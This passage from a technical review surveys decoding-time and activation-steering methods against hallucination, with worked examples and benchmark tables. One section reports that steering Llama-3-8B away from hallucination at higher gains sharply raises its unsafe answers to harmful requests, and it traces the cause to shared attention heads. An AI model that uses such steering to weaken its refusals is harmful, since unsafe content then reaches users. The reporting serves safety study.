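where M(v) is the average log-probability of token v in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the others. Context-aware decoding has the same form, with α in place of k and G(v) in place of M(v). But G(v) depends on the passage in the prompt, whereas M(v) comes from the example contexts and is the same for every prompt.

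A token's probability rises with k as long as its M is above the average M of the current prediction. Stronger steering raises that average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise to a peak and then fall, with tokens outside the target concept peaking first. Tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely, while those with the lowest M become less likely throughout. The combined probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve.

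Suppose that a model can continue an answer about the mayor with "Rivera" (out of date), "Chen" (correct) or "I", the start of "I have no comment". The vector comes from true and false answers, and M happens to be 0, 1 and 2 for the three tokens:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chen | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| I (have no comment) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

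As k increases, the probability of avoiding a false answer keeps rising, from 40% to 98%, but the probability of the correct name peaks at about k = 1.2 and then falls as refusal becomes more likely. ITI's sweep had the same pattern. The example also makes the favorable assumption that M is higher for Chen than for Rivera, which the construction of a real vector does not ensure.

For small gains, the theory gives the cost as

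increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · k² · (average variance of M over the possible next tokens)

The formula has no term proportional to k because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. Halving k therefore cuts the increase in cross-entropy to about a quarter, but only roughly halves the change in a favoured token's probability. In the mayor example the variance is 0.35, so the formula gives an increase of 0.04 at k = 0.5 and 0.17 at k = 1. This is a good argument for gentle steering on text that the model already predicts well. The assumption of perfect training fails on TruthfulQA, where the model's predictions are often wrong.

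Real transformers also normalise the hidden state before computing the logits. As k grows, the vector outweighs everything else in the hidden state, the prediction stops depending on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and lying. They used a judge model to check whether each concept was present in the steered completions. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, except where punctuation dominated the output. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around k = 0 in every model. None of the concepts was factual accuracy. The closest was lying, and when models were steered toward it at a gain of 200, the most likely next words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". A model can produce such words about dishonesty without lying. A vector for truthfulness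 could likewise make a model talk about truth without making its answers more accurate.

### Measured curves for reasoning and confidence

Accuracy on reasoning tasks also rises and then falls with the gain. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, introduced USteer, which computes a new direction at every step. In several layers near the top of the network, it finds the token that the layer currently ranks first and measures how closely the normalised hidden state z aligns with that token's output vector w:

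g = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

USteer then moves the hidden state a fixed distance k in whichever direction raises this confidence score fastest. BRACS instead fixes the direction and varies the distance.

On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy on commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and on GSM8K improved as the gain k rose from zero, but began to decline by k = 0.5. The best gain for this model ranged from 0.03 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, to 0.3 on GSM8K. For Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, it was as high as 0.9. With the gain chosen for each benchmark, USteer improved on greedy decoding by 1.6 to 4.8 points for Llama and by 0.4 points (one question out of 254) to 2.2 points for Qwen.

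USteer raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the quarter of examples where Llama was least confident, which implies a gain of only about 1.2 points on the rest. The other three methods compared, DoLa, ITI and TruthX (which learns a truthful direction with a trained network), also helped most on that quarter, so the pattern may partly reflect more room for improvement there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that USteer can reinforce a confident error, because it pushes towards a token that the layer already favours.

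A vector can also change how confident a model sounds without changing its answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They steered the models away from overconfidence only in the second stage, using ten components to which they had traced inflated scores. The table shows results on PopQA. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated confidence, so it also improves when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Lower values are better for both.

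| Gain | Calibration error, Qwen2.5-3B | Calibration error, Llama-3.2-3B | Brier score, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

The best gain for Llama depends on the measure. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 improves calibration error but worsens the Brier score. A model that stated the same confidence for every answer could have no calibration error if that number matched its overall accuracy, but users couldn't tell which answers to trust. Better calibration here also doesn't remove any hallucinations, because the answers stay the same.

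### Choosing a gain on held-out data

The usual way to choose a gain is to try several on sample data and keep the best. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds a limit on how much the model's other abilities may suffer. Raj steered seven behaviours, including hallucination and refusal, both up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj chose the gain with the largest effect on the behaviour that kept the loss on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within that limit. Raj then tested the chosen gain, unchanged, on new questions.

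The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the selection data (0.125), but staying within the limit was harder. With a 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable gain other than zero. Of the remaining 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did both, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did.

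Some of the failures at 1 point are probably noise. If steering changed 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, with as many improving as getting worse, the confidence interval would still extend about one point below zero.

The 3-point limit also protects only the abilities measured by its three tests. At the gains chosen under this limit, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not among those tests, fell by an average of 10.2 points. However, the GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. On Wikipedia text, the rise in cross-entropy closely followed the length of the added vector relative to that of the hidden state (rank correlation 0.82). This ratio is more informative than the gain alone because hidden states differ in length across layers and models.

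The hallucination vector moved TruthfulQA's two-choice answers in the intended direction in seven of eight tests, but it failed in free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model gave unsteered answers an average hallucination score of 1.86. Steering towards hallucination raised the score to about 2.08, and so did steering away from it. The free-text test had only 24 prompts per behaviour, but its results suggest that a steering strength chosen on multiple-choice questions may not work for a system that writes paragraphs.

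Shortening the intervention is an alternative to reducing the gain. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusing harmful requests, using the strongest effect that kept at least 80% of the model's general capability score. Steering only a short prefix kept most of the effect and did less damage than steering the whole response. However, a refusal usually depends on its first few words, while many invented objects appear late in a caption.

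### Choosing a gain for each prompt or phrase

No single gain can suit every prompt if the best gain varies between prompts. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) propose Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering, which draws candidate gains from a normal distribution. The distribution's mean and spread depend on the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the prompt's concept, with a wider spread when the similarity is low. The method tries each candidate and compares how far it shifts the logits in the intended direction. On Llama 3 8B, the reported efficacy rose from 53.4% to 61.7%. But the experiments mostly concern behaviours such as coordination and deception, and a large shift in the logits doesn't mean that the new answer is true.

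A reward that compares the text with the evidence is a better guide. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, found that hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions peak at the start of each phrase. Their decoder scores each phrase against the image and searches for a better one if the reward R is below a threshold τ. It first tries several opening tokens without any contrast and keeps the one with the highest reward. If that is not enough, it tries a small contrast strength δ, measures the slope, and estimates the strength that would reach the threshold:

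slope = (R(δ) − R(0)) / δ

α = δ + η · (τ − R(δ)) / slope, with η ≥ 1

Suppose R is 0.20 without contrast and 0.24 at δ = 0.5, and τ = 0.30. The slope is 0.08, so with η = 1 the next strength to try is 0.5 + 0.06 / 0.08 = 1.25. The decoder then checks the reward at that strength. Zhang and colleagues note that the reward doesn't always rise with α, so the search stays within fixed bounds and uses the best candidate if the estimate is unreliable.

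The method requires some training because its reward model is a version of CLIP trained on phrases that LLaVA itself had labelled as grounded or hallucinated. This avoids human labels, but the reward can inherit LLaVA's misjudgements. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, while coverage of real objects fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. These results come from choosing both the opening token and the strength, so they don't show how much the adaptive strength contributed.

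### Side effects on safety and on reading

Steering towards truthfulness can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, extracted a hallucination direction from it, and steered the original model the opposite way. The table shows accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the percentage of harmful requests in two safety benchmarks that received an unsafe answer:

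| Gain away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to a gain of 2, the model mostly kept refusing, but accuracy improved by only 1.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement came at higher gains, where the model stopped refusing reliably. ITI and TruthX also increased unsafe answers, so the problem isn't limited to this vector. Mahmoud and colleagues trace it to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. When they disrupted the 20 heads with the greatest overlap, unsafe answers increased sharply.

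The part of a steering vector that reduces safety may be removable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes learning a direction that accounts for the loss of safety and subtracting it from the vector while keeping the intended effect. In earlier work, subtracting only the model's refusal direction did not fully restore safety.

Steering can also harm behaviour closely related to what the vector is meant to improve. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow a passage that contradicts their memory. The models became more faithful, and their fluency, benchmark scores and accuracy without a passage held up. But irrelevant or misleading passages misled them more often, as distractors did with context-aware decoding. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks Goyal and Daumé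 III reviewed had tested for this kind of side effect. A capability budget based on general knowledge and mathematics would not detect it either.

### When strength should follow severity

BRACS makes its correction proportional to the shortfall, the distance between the grounding score and the threshold. A simple calculation shows when this is the right rule. Suppose that a correction of size s brings a benefit of b · s at a given step and does damage of ½ · c · s², the quadratic form that the theory predicts for small gains. The net benefit is greatest at

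s = b / c

A correction proportional to the shortfall is therefore best if b is proportional to the shortfall and c is about the same at every step. In the theory, c is the variance of M over the possible next tokens. This variance is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and larger when the probability is spread over tokens with different values of M, so c is unlikely to be the same at every step.

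The benefit b depends on how likely the step is to be wrong and on whether the vector leads to a better token. The shortfall may not measure either. In Jana and colleagues' captions, hallucination was much more common in the lowest-scoring group of object words than in the other groups, which all had roughly the same rate. That pattern fits a constant correction below a threshold at least as well as one proportional to the shortfall. Words such as "of" may attend weakly to the image and have a large shortfall although there is nothing to correct. If the score is based on uncertainty, a confident error has almost no shortfall.

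Some severe errors also can't be corrected at any steering strength. In the *HACK* experiments, steering reduced hallucinations when the model had the relevant knowledge but not when it lacked it. If a model has never learned who the mayor is, b is zero, and stronger steering only adds damage.

The search by Zhang and colleagues relies less on these assumptions because it measures the slope for each phrase and checks the result. To test whether a single-pass method should set strength in proportion to the shortfall, one could sort held-out steps by shortfall and apply several fixed strengths to each group. The proportional rule would be justified if the best strength rose steadily with shortfall. USteer's results by confidence don't settle this, because they show that the same gain helps uncertain examples more but don't show that those examples need a larger gain.

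## Going back, regenerating or declining to answer

A gate that acts before the model writes a token can still miss an error, and the model then continues from the wrong word. Suppose a model answers the question about the mayor with "Rivera" when the correct name is Chen. Its next sentence will probably describe when Rivera took office. Reweighting tokens at that point can produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person, as Huang observes. A method has to delete the name to change it, but it can also draft several continuations and keep one, or decline to answer.

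### Repairing an answer that has already gone wrong

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested whether editing a hidden state can correct such an answer. Akarlar gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and sampled 20 completions for each. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, when completing a prompt about the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw and sometimes named Yangon.

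Akarlar used activation patching to copy the hidden state at one layer from a correct run into a hallucinated run of the same prompt, just after the first token, and then let the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. Patching the best layer repaired 33.3% of the hallucinated runs, and the average over all layers was 16.0%. As a control, patching in states from correct runs of other prompts repaired 12.5%. Sampling a new completion without any edit gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Copying a state from a hallucinated run into a correct one spoiled 87.5% of the correct runs at the most damaging layer and 68.5% on average.

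A single late edit therefore usually failed to rescue an answer, but the rates are uncertain. The 33.3% repair rate has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 53%, and its difference from the control with other prompts is borderline (p = 0.056). Different tests of the same layer and step gave repair rates from 12.5% to 33.3% and spoiling rates from 58% to 87.5%. Akarlar concludes that repair needs sustained intervention because patching four steps in a row raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, but patching one step at that layer also reached 33.3% in another test in the paper.

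The contrast between repairing and spoiling is hard to interpret because the spoiling direction had no control of its own. The model rarely answered these prompts correctly even without an edit, so any disturbance might have pushed many correct runs towards an error. The patch also seems to leave the first token in place, so the study doesn't test what happens when a method deletes the wrong word and writes a new one.

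The 10.4% is a rough estimate of the chance that a new sample will be correct. If every prompt had that rate, eight new samples would include at least one correct answer 58% of the time, but the method would still need a way to identify it.

### Deleting words that leave no faithful continuation

Sometimes a harmless word leads to an error. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text by someone who lives with a dog. After "I live", the model gives "in" a higher probability than "with". A place should come next, but the text names none, so the model spreads its probability over many places and no next token reaches 20%. The paper's method, CoBa, treats this low probability as a warning, deletes "in" and generates "I live with my dog" instead.

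The search has four steps:

1. CoBa rejects a proposed token if its probability is below a threshold, which is 0.2 for Flan-T5. A stricter version also rejects a token whose vector is too far from those of all the tokens in the source.
2. It looks for another token that passes, and keeps a record of those it has rejected.
3. If no token passes, it deletes the previous token and searches again from there.
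4. If the search takes more than ten times as many steps as the maximum summary length, CoBa gives up and uses greedy decoding. Fewer than 3% of summaries reached this limit at moderate thresholds.

On news summaries by Flan-T5 XL, CoBa raised AlignScore, a learned measure of whether the source supports a summary, from 0.765 to 0.821. The stricter version of CoBa reached 0.865. Summary lengths stayed similar, so the gain doesn't come from shorter summaries. Context-aware decoding scored 0.746, below the original 0.765. Another method, Lookahead, drafts the rest of the summary for each of the five most likely next tokens before choosing one. It scored 0.816 but took more than ten times as long as CoBa. With LLaMA, the stricter version's gains were smaller, between 0.007 and 0.028 on three sets of news articles.

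A low probability can also reflect uncertainty about wording. If six synonyms share the probability equally, none reaches 20%, although all may be correct. The probability test also misses confident errors. The distance test can catch some of these, but it favours words that appear in the source. In one example, the stricter version changed "Scunthorpe United" to "Scunthorpe" because the article never gives the football club's full name. This made the summary more faithful to the article but removed a true detail.

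### Rewinding before steering

Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB) combines deletion with a steering vector. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, train truth probes on attention heads, as in inference-time intervention, and select the 24 most accurate heads. From the tenth token on, the software averages their estimates that the answer is untrue. This average is the risk R, and the gain is

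k = 60 · R if R > τ, and 0 otherwise

with τ = 0.4 in the best setting for written answers. The first time that R exceeds τ, the software deletes the last ten tokens and steers every later token with the same gain. It doesn't check again. A risk of 0.55, for example, gives a gain of 33 for the rest of the answer.

The table shows joint scores for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, again the product of the true and informative shares.

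| Method | Joint score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Steering every token, as in inference-time intervention | 76.1 |
| FASB without rewinding | 62.1 |
| FASB, with the decision based on the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB with a fixed gain | 82.1 |
| FASB, rewinding to the start of the answer | 81.6 |
| Full answer first, then a rewind to the start | 82.0 |

Rewinding adds 18 points to the score, which supports the claim that late correction is less effective better than the patching study does. But most rewinds start the answer over. At τ = 0.4, 304 of the 407 detections came within the first ten tokens, and in those cases the software deleted everything the model had written. The benefit of adapting the gain to the risk is less clear. A fixed gain did slightly better on written answers, but the adaptive gain did better on multiple-choice questions with one correct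 option (48.7% against 43.0%).

Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering without rewinding is worse than no steering, but their threshold tests give reason to doubt this. At τ = 0.9, where the gate should rarely open, the joint score was 54.9, compared with 66.5 for the baseline, mainly because 84.4% of answers were informative, compared with 99.5% for the baseline. The steered and unsteered runs may therefore differ in something other than steering.

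A second, training-free version of FASB replaces the probes with the average activations for true and false answers, and steers along the difference between the two averages. Its joint score was 83.9, higher than the probe version's. Its answers were true less often (88.4% against 93.9%) but informative more often (95.0% against 85.8%).

### Drafting several continuations and keeping one

A method can also compare several drafts before it commits to any of them. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, select drafts by how the model divides its attention between the source and its own answer. For each attention head they compute

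lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_answer)

where A_source is the average attention weight on a source token and A_answer is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. If 1,000 source tokens share 60% of the attention and 50 answer tokens share the rest, the averages are 0.0006 and 0.008 and the ratio is 0.07. The first token has no earlier answer text to compare with. *LEMON* (2026), which reuses the ratio as a feature for monitoring other models, sets A_answer to zero there, so the ratio is 1 whatever the model attends to.

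A linear classifier turns the ratios of all 1,024 heads into a score. It was trained on about 1,000 summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinations, so the method does require some training. The classifier can't rank single tokens, because all candidates for the next token share the same attention pattern. The decoder therefore samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one with the best score and repeats.

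On 1,000 news articles, this raised the share of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's summaries without a hallucination from 49.0% to 58.6%. On Natural Questions, the same classifier raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%. On the news articles, classifiers based on hidden states scored 47.5% to 48.9% with the same sampling procedure, so drawing eight samples doesn't explain the gain.

In some heads, a higher ratio predicted a correct continuation. In others, a lower ratio did, meaning more attention to the answer so far. The detector needed both kinds of head to work well. Chuang and colleagues also note that the method can't help if all eight pieces are wrong.

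Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, check text at three levels. Each candidate token receives the score

0.6 · cos(h, h_mean) + 0.4 · p

where h is the candidate's hidden state, h_mean is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far and p is the candidate's probability. The software drops candidates that score below 0.4 and groups the accepted tokens into segments. A segment's score combines its token scores, the smoothness of its hidden states and its similarity to the input. The software keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. In between, it rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. Finally it assembles the segments into a complete answer and regenerates if the overall score is below 0.7. If that also fails, the system replies that it cannot answer.

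The token score rewards consistency with earlier text, which may be wrong. A token with a probability of 0.05 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.56 and passes, while one with a probability of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.38 and fails. So after "Rivera", a detail that fits Rivera could score higher than a return to Chen.

Across seven question sets, Token-Guard raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average token F1 from 28.3 to 51.0, compared with 34.7 for the best alternative. A better answer format can also raise F1. In an ablation on two of the sets, removing Token-Guard's own prompt, which prescribes a format and tells the model to rely on the input, lowered F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores lowered it to 37.3. On four sets, Token-Guard took an average of 113 seconds per answer, against 10 seconds for ordinary step-by-step prompting. Huang argues that such comparisons need equal budgets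 of tokens or time, because a method that can revisit an error has chances to correct it that a single pass lacks.

### Counting errors when a system may decline

Once a system can decline, one error rate is no longer enough. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. The error among answered questions is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers, and the error per question asked is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions. These three quantities are linked:

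error per question asked = coverage × error among answered questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. The table compares this with two ways of declining:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error among answered | Error per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Decline half at random | 35 | 15 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Decline 20, of which 15 would be wrong | 65 | 15 | 80% | 19% | 15% |

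Declining at random halves the number of errors, but it also halves the number of correct answers because it doesn't distinguish between the two. The last rule leaves as many errors as declining at random but keeps 65 correct answers, because it mostly declines questions that the model would get wrong.

### Mixing a refusal into the prediction

Contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA) builds the option to decline into each token's score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, run the model with three prompts. One contains only the question, one adds the passage, and one also tells the model to decline if it lacks the answer. CDA mixes their logits:

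z = w_m · z_memory + w_p · z_passage + (1 − w_m − w_p) · z_abstain

The weights depend on how much more certain the model becomes when it sees the real question or passage instead of a placeholder. If H is the entropy with the real input and H₀ is the entropy with the placeholder, the confidence that fits the paper's description is

r = max(H₀ − H, 0) / H₀

and the weights are w_m = r_m² / (r_m + r_p) and w_p = r_p² / (r_m + r_p). If r is 0.2 for memory and 0.8 for the passage, the weights are 0.04 and 0.64, which leaves 0.32 for the abstaining prompt. If both confidences are 0.1, the abstaining prompt receives 0.90.

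Kim and colleagues tested CDA on equal numbers of questions that each model could and couldn't answer from memory. They paired every question once with a useful passage and once with a similar but useless one, so a quarter of the cases had no source for the answer. What the paper calls coverage also counts correct refusals, but its scores are enough to recover the quantities defined above. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, in percent:

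| Method | Coverage | Correct, of all questions | Error among answered | Error per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the passage | 99.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
| Prompt that allows declining | 51.9 | 38.4 | 26.1 | 13.5 |
| Most certain prompt at the first token | 66.1 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 17.1 |
| CDA | 70.1 | 52.3 | 25.4 | 17.8 |

The prompt that allows declining gives fewer wrong answers than CDA only because it answers fewer questions. Among answered questions, the two error rates are almost the same, and CDA gives many more correct answers. A simpler method keeps most of CDA's advantage without mixing at every step. It compares the three prompts once, at the first token, and continues with the most certain one. Its error rate among answered questions is nearly identical to CDA's, and its coverage is four points lower.

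How often CDA declines to answer also depends on the model. It declined 61% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only 31% of those from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, with Llama-2-7B-Chat. All the passages in these tests were factually correct, but in practice an outdated article could make the model confident in "Rivera", and CDA would then give that article a high weight.

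Ordinary contrast can instead make a model decline less often, as happened with context-aware decoding and AdaCAD in the GRACE experiments. The formula for visual contrastive decoding carries a similar risk. Suppose a model given a dim photograph assigns "unclear" a probability of 0.45 and "red" 0.40, and adding noise to the image changes these to 0.70 and 0.15. At α = 1, the scores are 0.45² / 0.70 = 0.29 for "unclear" and 0.40² / 0.15 = 1.07 for "red". Degrading the image makes the cautious answer more likely, so the contrast penalizes it and favors the definite one.

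### Setting the refusal threshold with a guarantee

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold for declining so that the expected error rate stays below a limit. According to Huang, the method samples several responses to a question and assesses how similar they are. The system can then answer if the similarity is at least τ and decline otherwise. To set τ, a developer needs calibration questions with known answers. Raising τ can only remove answers, so the number of wrong answers never increases. In the standard calculation, the developer picks the lowest τ for which

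(wrong answers + 1) / (calibration questions + 1) ≤ target error rate

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may get at most nine of them wrong. The added one allows for the worst case, in which the system also gets the next question wrong, making ten errors in 100 questions. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, its chance of being one of the errors is at most 10%.

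This limit applies to the error rate over all questions asked, including those the system declines. A system with poor similarity scores can meet it by declining almost everything, and its error rate on the questions it answers may be much higher than 10%. The guarantee is also an average over many questions and calibration samples, so it doesn't certify any particular answer.

The calculation assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same stable source meet this condition, but questions from a new subject or a later date may not. If an election replaces many mayors after calibration, the model's sampled answers may agree as closely as before while more of them are wrong, and the 10% limit no longer holds.

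## The methods compared, and whether their gains come from grounding

Conformal abstention has a guarantee about its error rate, while the other methods are supported by benchmark scores. The table compares ten methods by the evidence they use and by how they decide whether an output is grounded, when to intervene and how strongly.

| Method | Evidence | Sign of grounding | Gate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
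| CAD | Passage | The passage raises the token's probability | None | Fixed α |
| VCD | Image | The clean image gives the token a higher probability than a noisy copy | None | Fixed α |
| DoLa | Memory | The token's probability grows between an early layer and the last | None | Fixed |
| DeCoRe | Memory or passage | Disabling the copying heads lowers the token's probability | None | Entropy of the prediction |
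| ARR | Passage and memory | The more confident prediction | None, but the direction can change at each step | Divergence between the predictions |
| BRACS | Image | Raw attention to the image | G below τ | Distance to τ |
| EGDR | Image | Alignment with a visual direction | Risk above τ, which falls after an uncertain step | Fixed k |
| CoBa | Source text | The token's probability, and optionally its closeness to the source | Probability below τ | Deletes the token and tries another |
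| CDA | Passage and memory | The real input makes the model more certain than a placeholder | None | Confidence in each source |
| Conformal abstention | Memory | Similarity of sampled answers | Similarity below τ | Withholds the whole answer |

The methods also differ in what they need from the model and the developer. In the next table, a run is one pass through the network for one token.

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Extra computation |
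|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Logits | Choice of α | Second run |
| VCD | Logits | Choice of α and β | Second run |
| DoLa | Predictions from inner layers | Range of layers | Comparison of layers |
| DeCoRe | Attention heads | Search for the copying heads | Second run |
| ARR | Logits | None | Second run |
| BRACS | Hidden states and attention | Threshold, gain and layers | One small calculation per steered layer |
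| EGDR | Hidden states and logits | Vector, layer, gain and thresholds | One small calculation per token |
| CoBa | Token probabilities | Thresholds | Repeated steps after a deletion |
| CDA | Logits | None | Runs for several prompts |
| Conformal abstention | Text only | Questions with known answers | Several complete answers |

Six of the ten methods intervene at every decoding step. All ten judge grounding by a signal from the model itself, so a better benchmark score doesn't prove that the signal tracks the evidence. The score could also improve because the model samples less randomly, writes less or says "yes" more often. Two studies have tested these explanations for methods that contrast two predictions about an image.

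### Answering "yes" more often

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested VCD and self-introspective decoding (SID), which makes its weaker prediction from only the image tokens that receive little attention. They used greedy decoding and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the POPE questions about two collections of photographs, COCO and GQA.

On COCO's random questions, the uncorrected model answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although half of the objects were present. VCD raised that share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On GQA's adversarial questions, the uncorrected model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. These scores imply that, per 100 questions, VCD added a net 4.4 correct and 2.9 false "yes" answers on COCO, but 3.2 correct and 6.1 false ones on GQA.

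This happens because the noisy run mostly answered "no". On the COCO questions, it answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time. VCD is based on the assumption that noise makes the model fall back on its language habits and hallucinate, so that subtracting the noisy prediction removes the hallucination. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −0.5 with the clean image and −2.5 with the noisy one. At α = 1, VCD computes 2 × (−0.5) + 2.5 = 1.5, which raises the probability of "yes" from 38% to 82%, whether or not the object is there.

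An example from Yin and colleagues shows why the noisy run leans towards "no". LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As the noise increased, its count fell to three, two and then zero, so the noise was hiding objects rather than making the model invent them. VCD still answered four. The model had failed to recognise which fruits were uncut, and suppressing its language habits couldn't correct that.

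Two controls that add no visual information test whether the shift towards "yes" is enough to explain the gains. One appends "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a fixed margin. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the COCO questions.

| Question set | Greedy | VCD | SID | Prompt asks for "yes" | Close calls become "yes" |
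|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

The rule for close calls beat VCD on all three sets, and again with LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat. It also reproduced VCD's failure on GQA's adversarial questions, lowering accuracy to 76.4%. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also reports that vision-language models are biased in how often they answer "yes", particularly on GQA and another less familiar dataset.

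### What the plausibility constraint contributes

Many of the published gains are measured against sampling, where a contrastive method can improve just because its plausibility constraint removes unlikely options. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA is asked about a cell phone that isn't in the image. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives a wrong answer 8.8% of the time. At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, even without any contrast.

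The researchers then applied the constraint alone. They used the GQA questions, where the initial balance of answers was closer to even and extra "yes" answers help less. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy was as follows:

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with VCD, including the constraint | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
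| Greedy decoding, no correction | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

The constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial questions, and for 1.6 of the 2.8 points on the random questions. The paper says that the constraint turns sampling into an approximation of greedy decoding, but the approximation is loose at β = 0.1, because an option with a 20% chance can still be sampled. Sampling with the constraint alone scored at least four points below greedy decoding, and sampling with VCD also scored well below it. Turning sampling off therefore improves yes/no accuracy more than adding VCD does.

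VCD also failed to improve on greedy decoding outside POPE. The perception score on MME fell from 1,475 to 1,390, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%. SID had similar losses.

### Whether the correction can tell right from wrong

VCD and a crude "yes" rule could reach equal accuracy by changing different answers, so Bendre and colleagues measured the correction on each of 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with VCD, SID and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which makes its weaker prediction by adding a misleading instruction.

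For each question, let m be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The correction adds α · Δ to this margin, where

Δ = m with the normal input − m with the degraded input

A method that suppresses hallucination should give a lower Δ when a "yes" is false than when it is true. The researchers ranked all the questions that the model had answered "yes" (about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly) by how far the correction pushed the answer away from "yes". An AUC (called AUROC earlier) of 0.5 means that this ranking separates the wrong answers from the correct ones no better than chance.

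| | VCD | ICD | SID |
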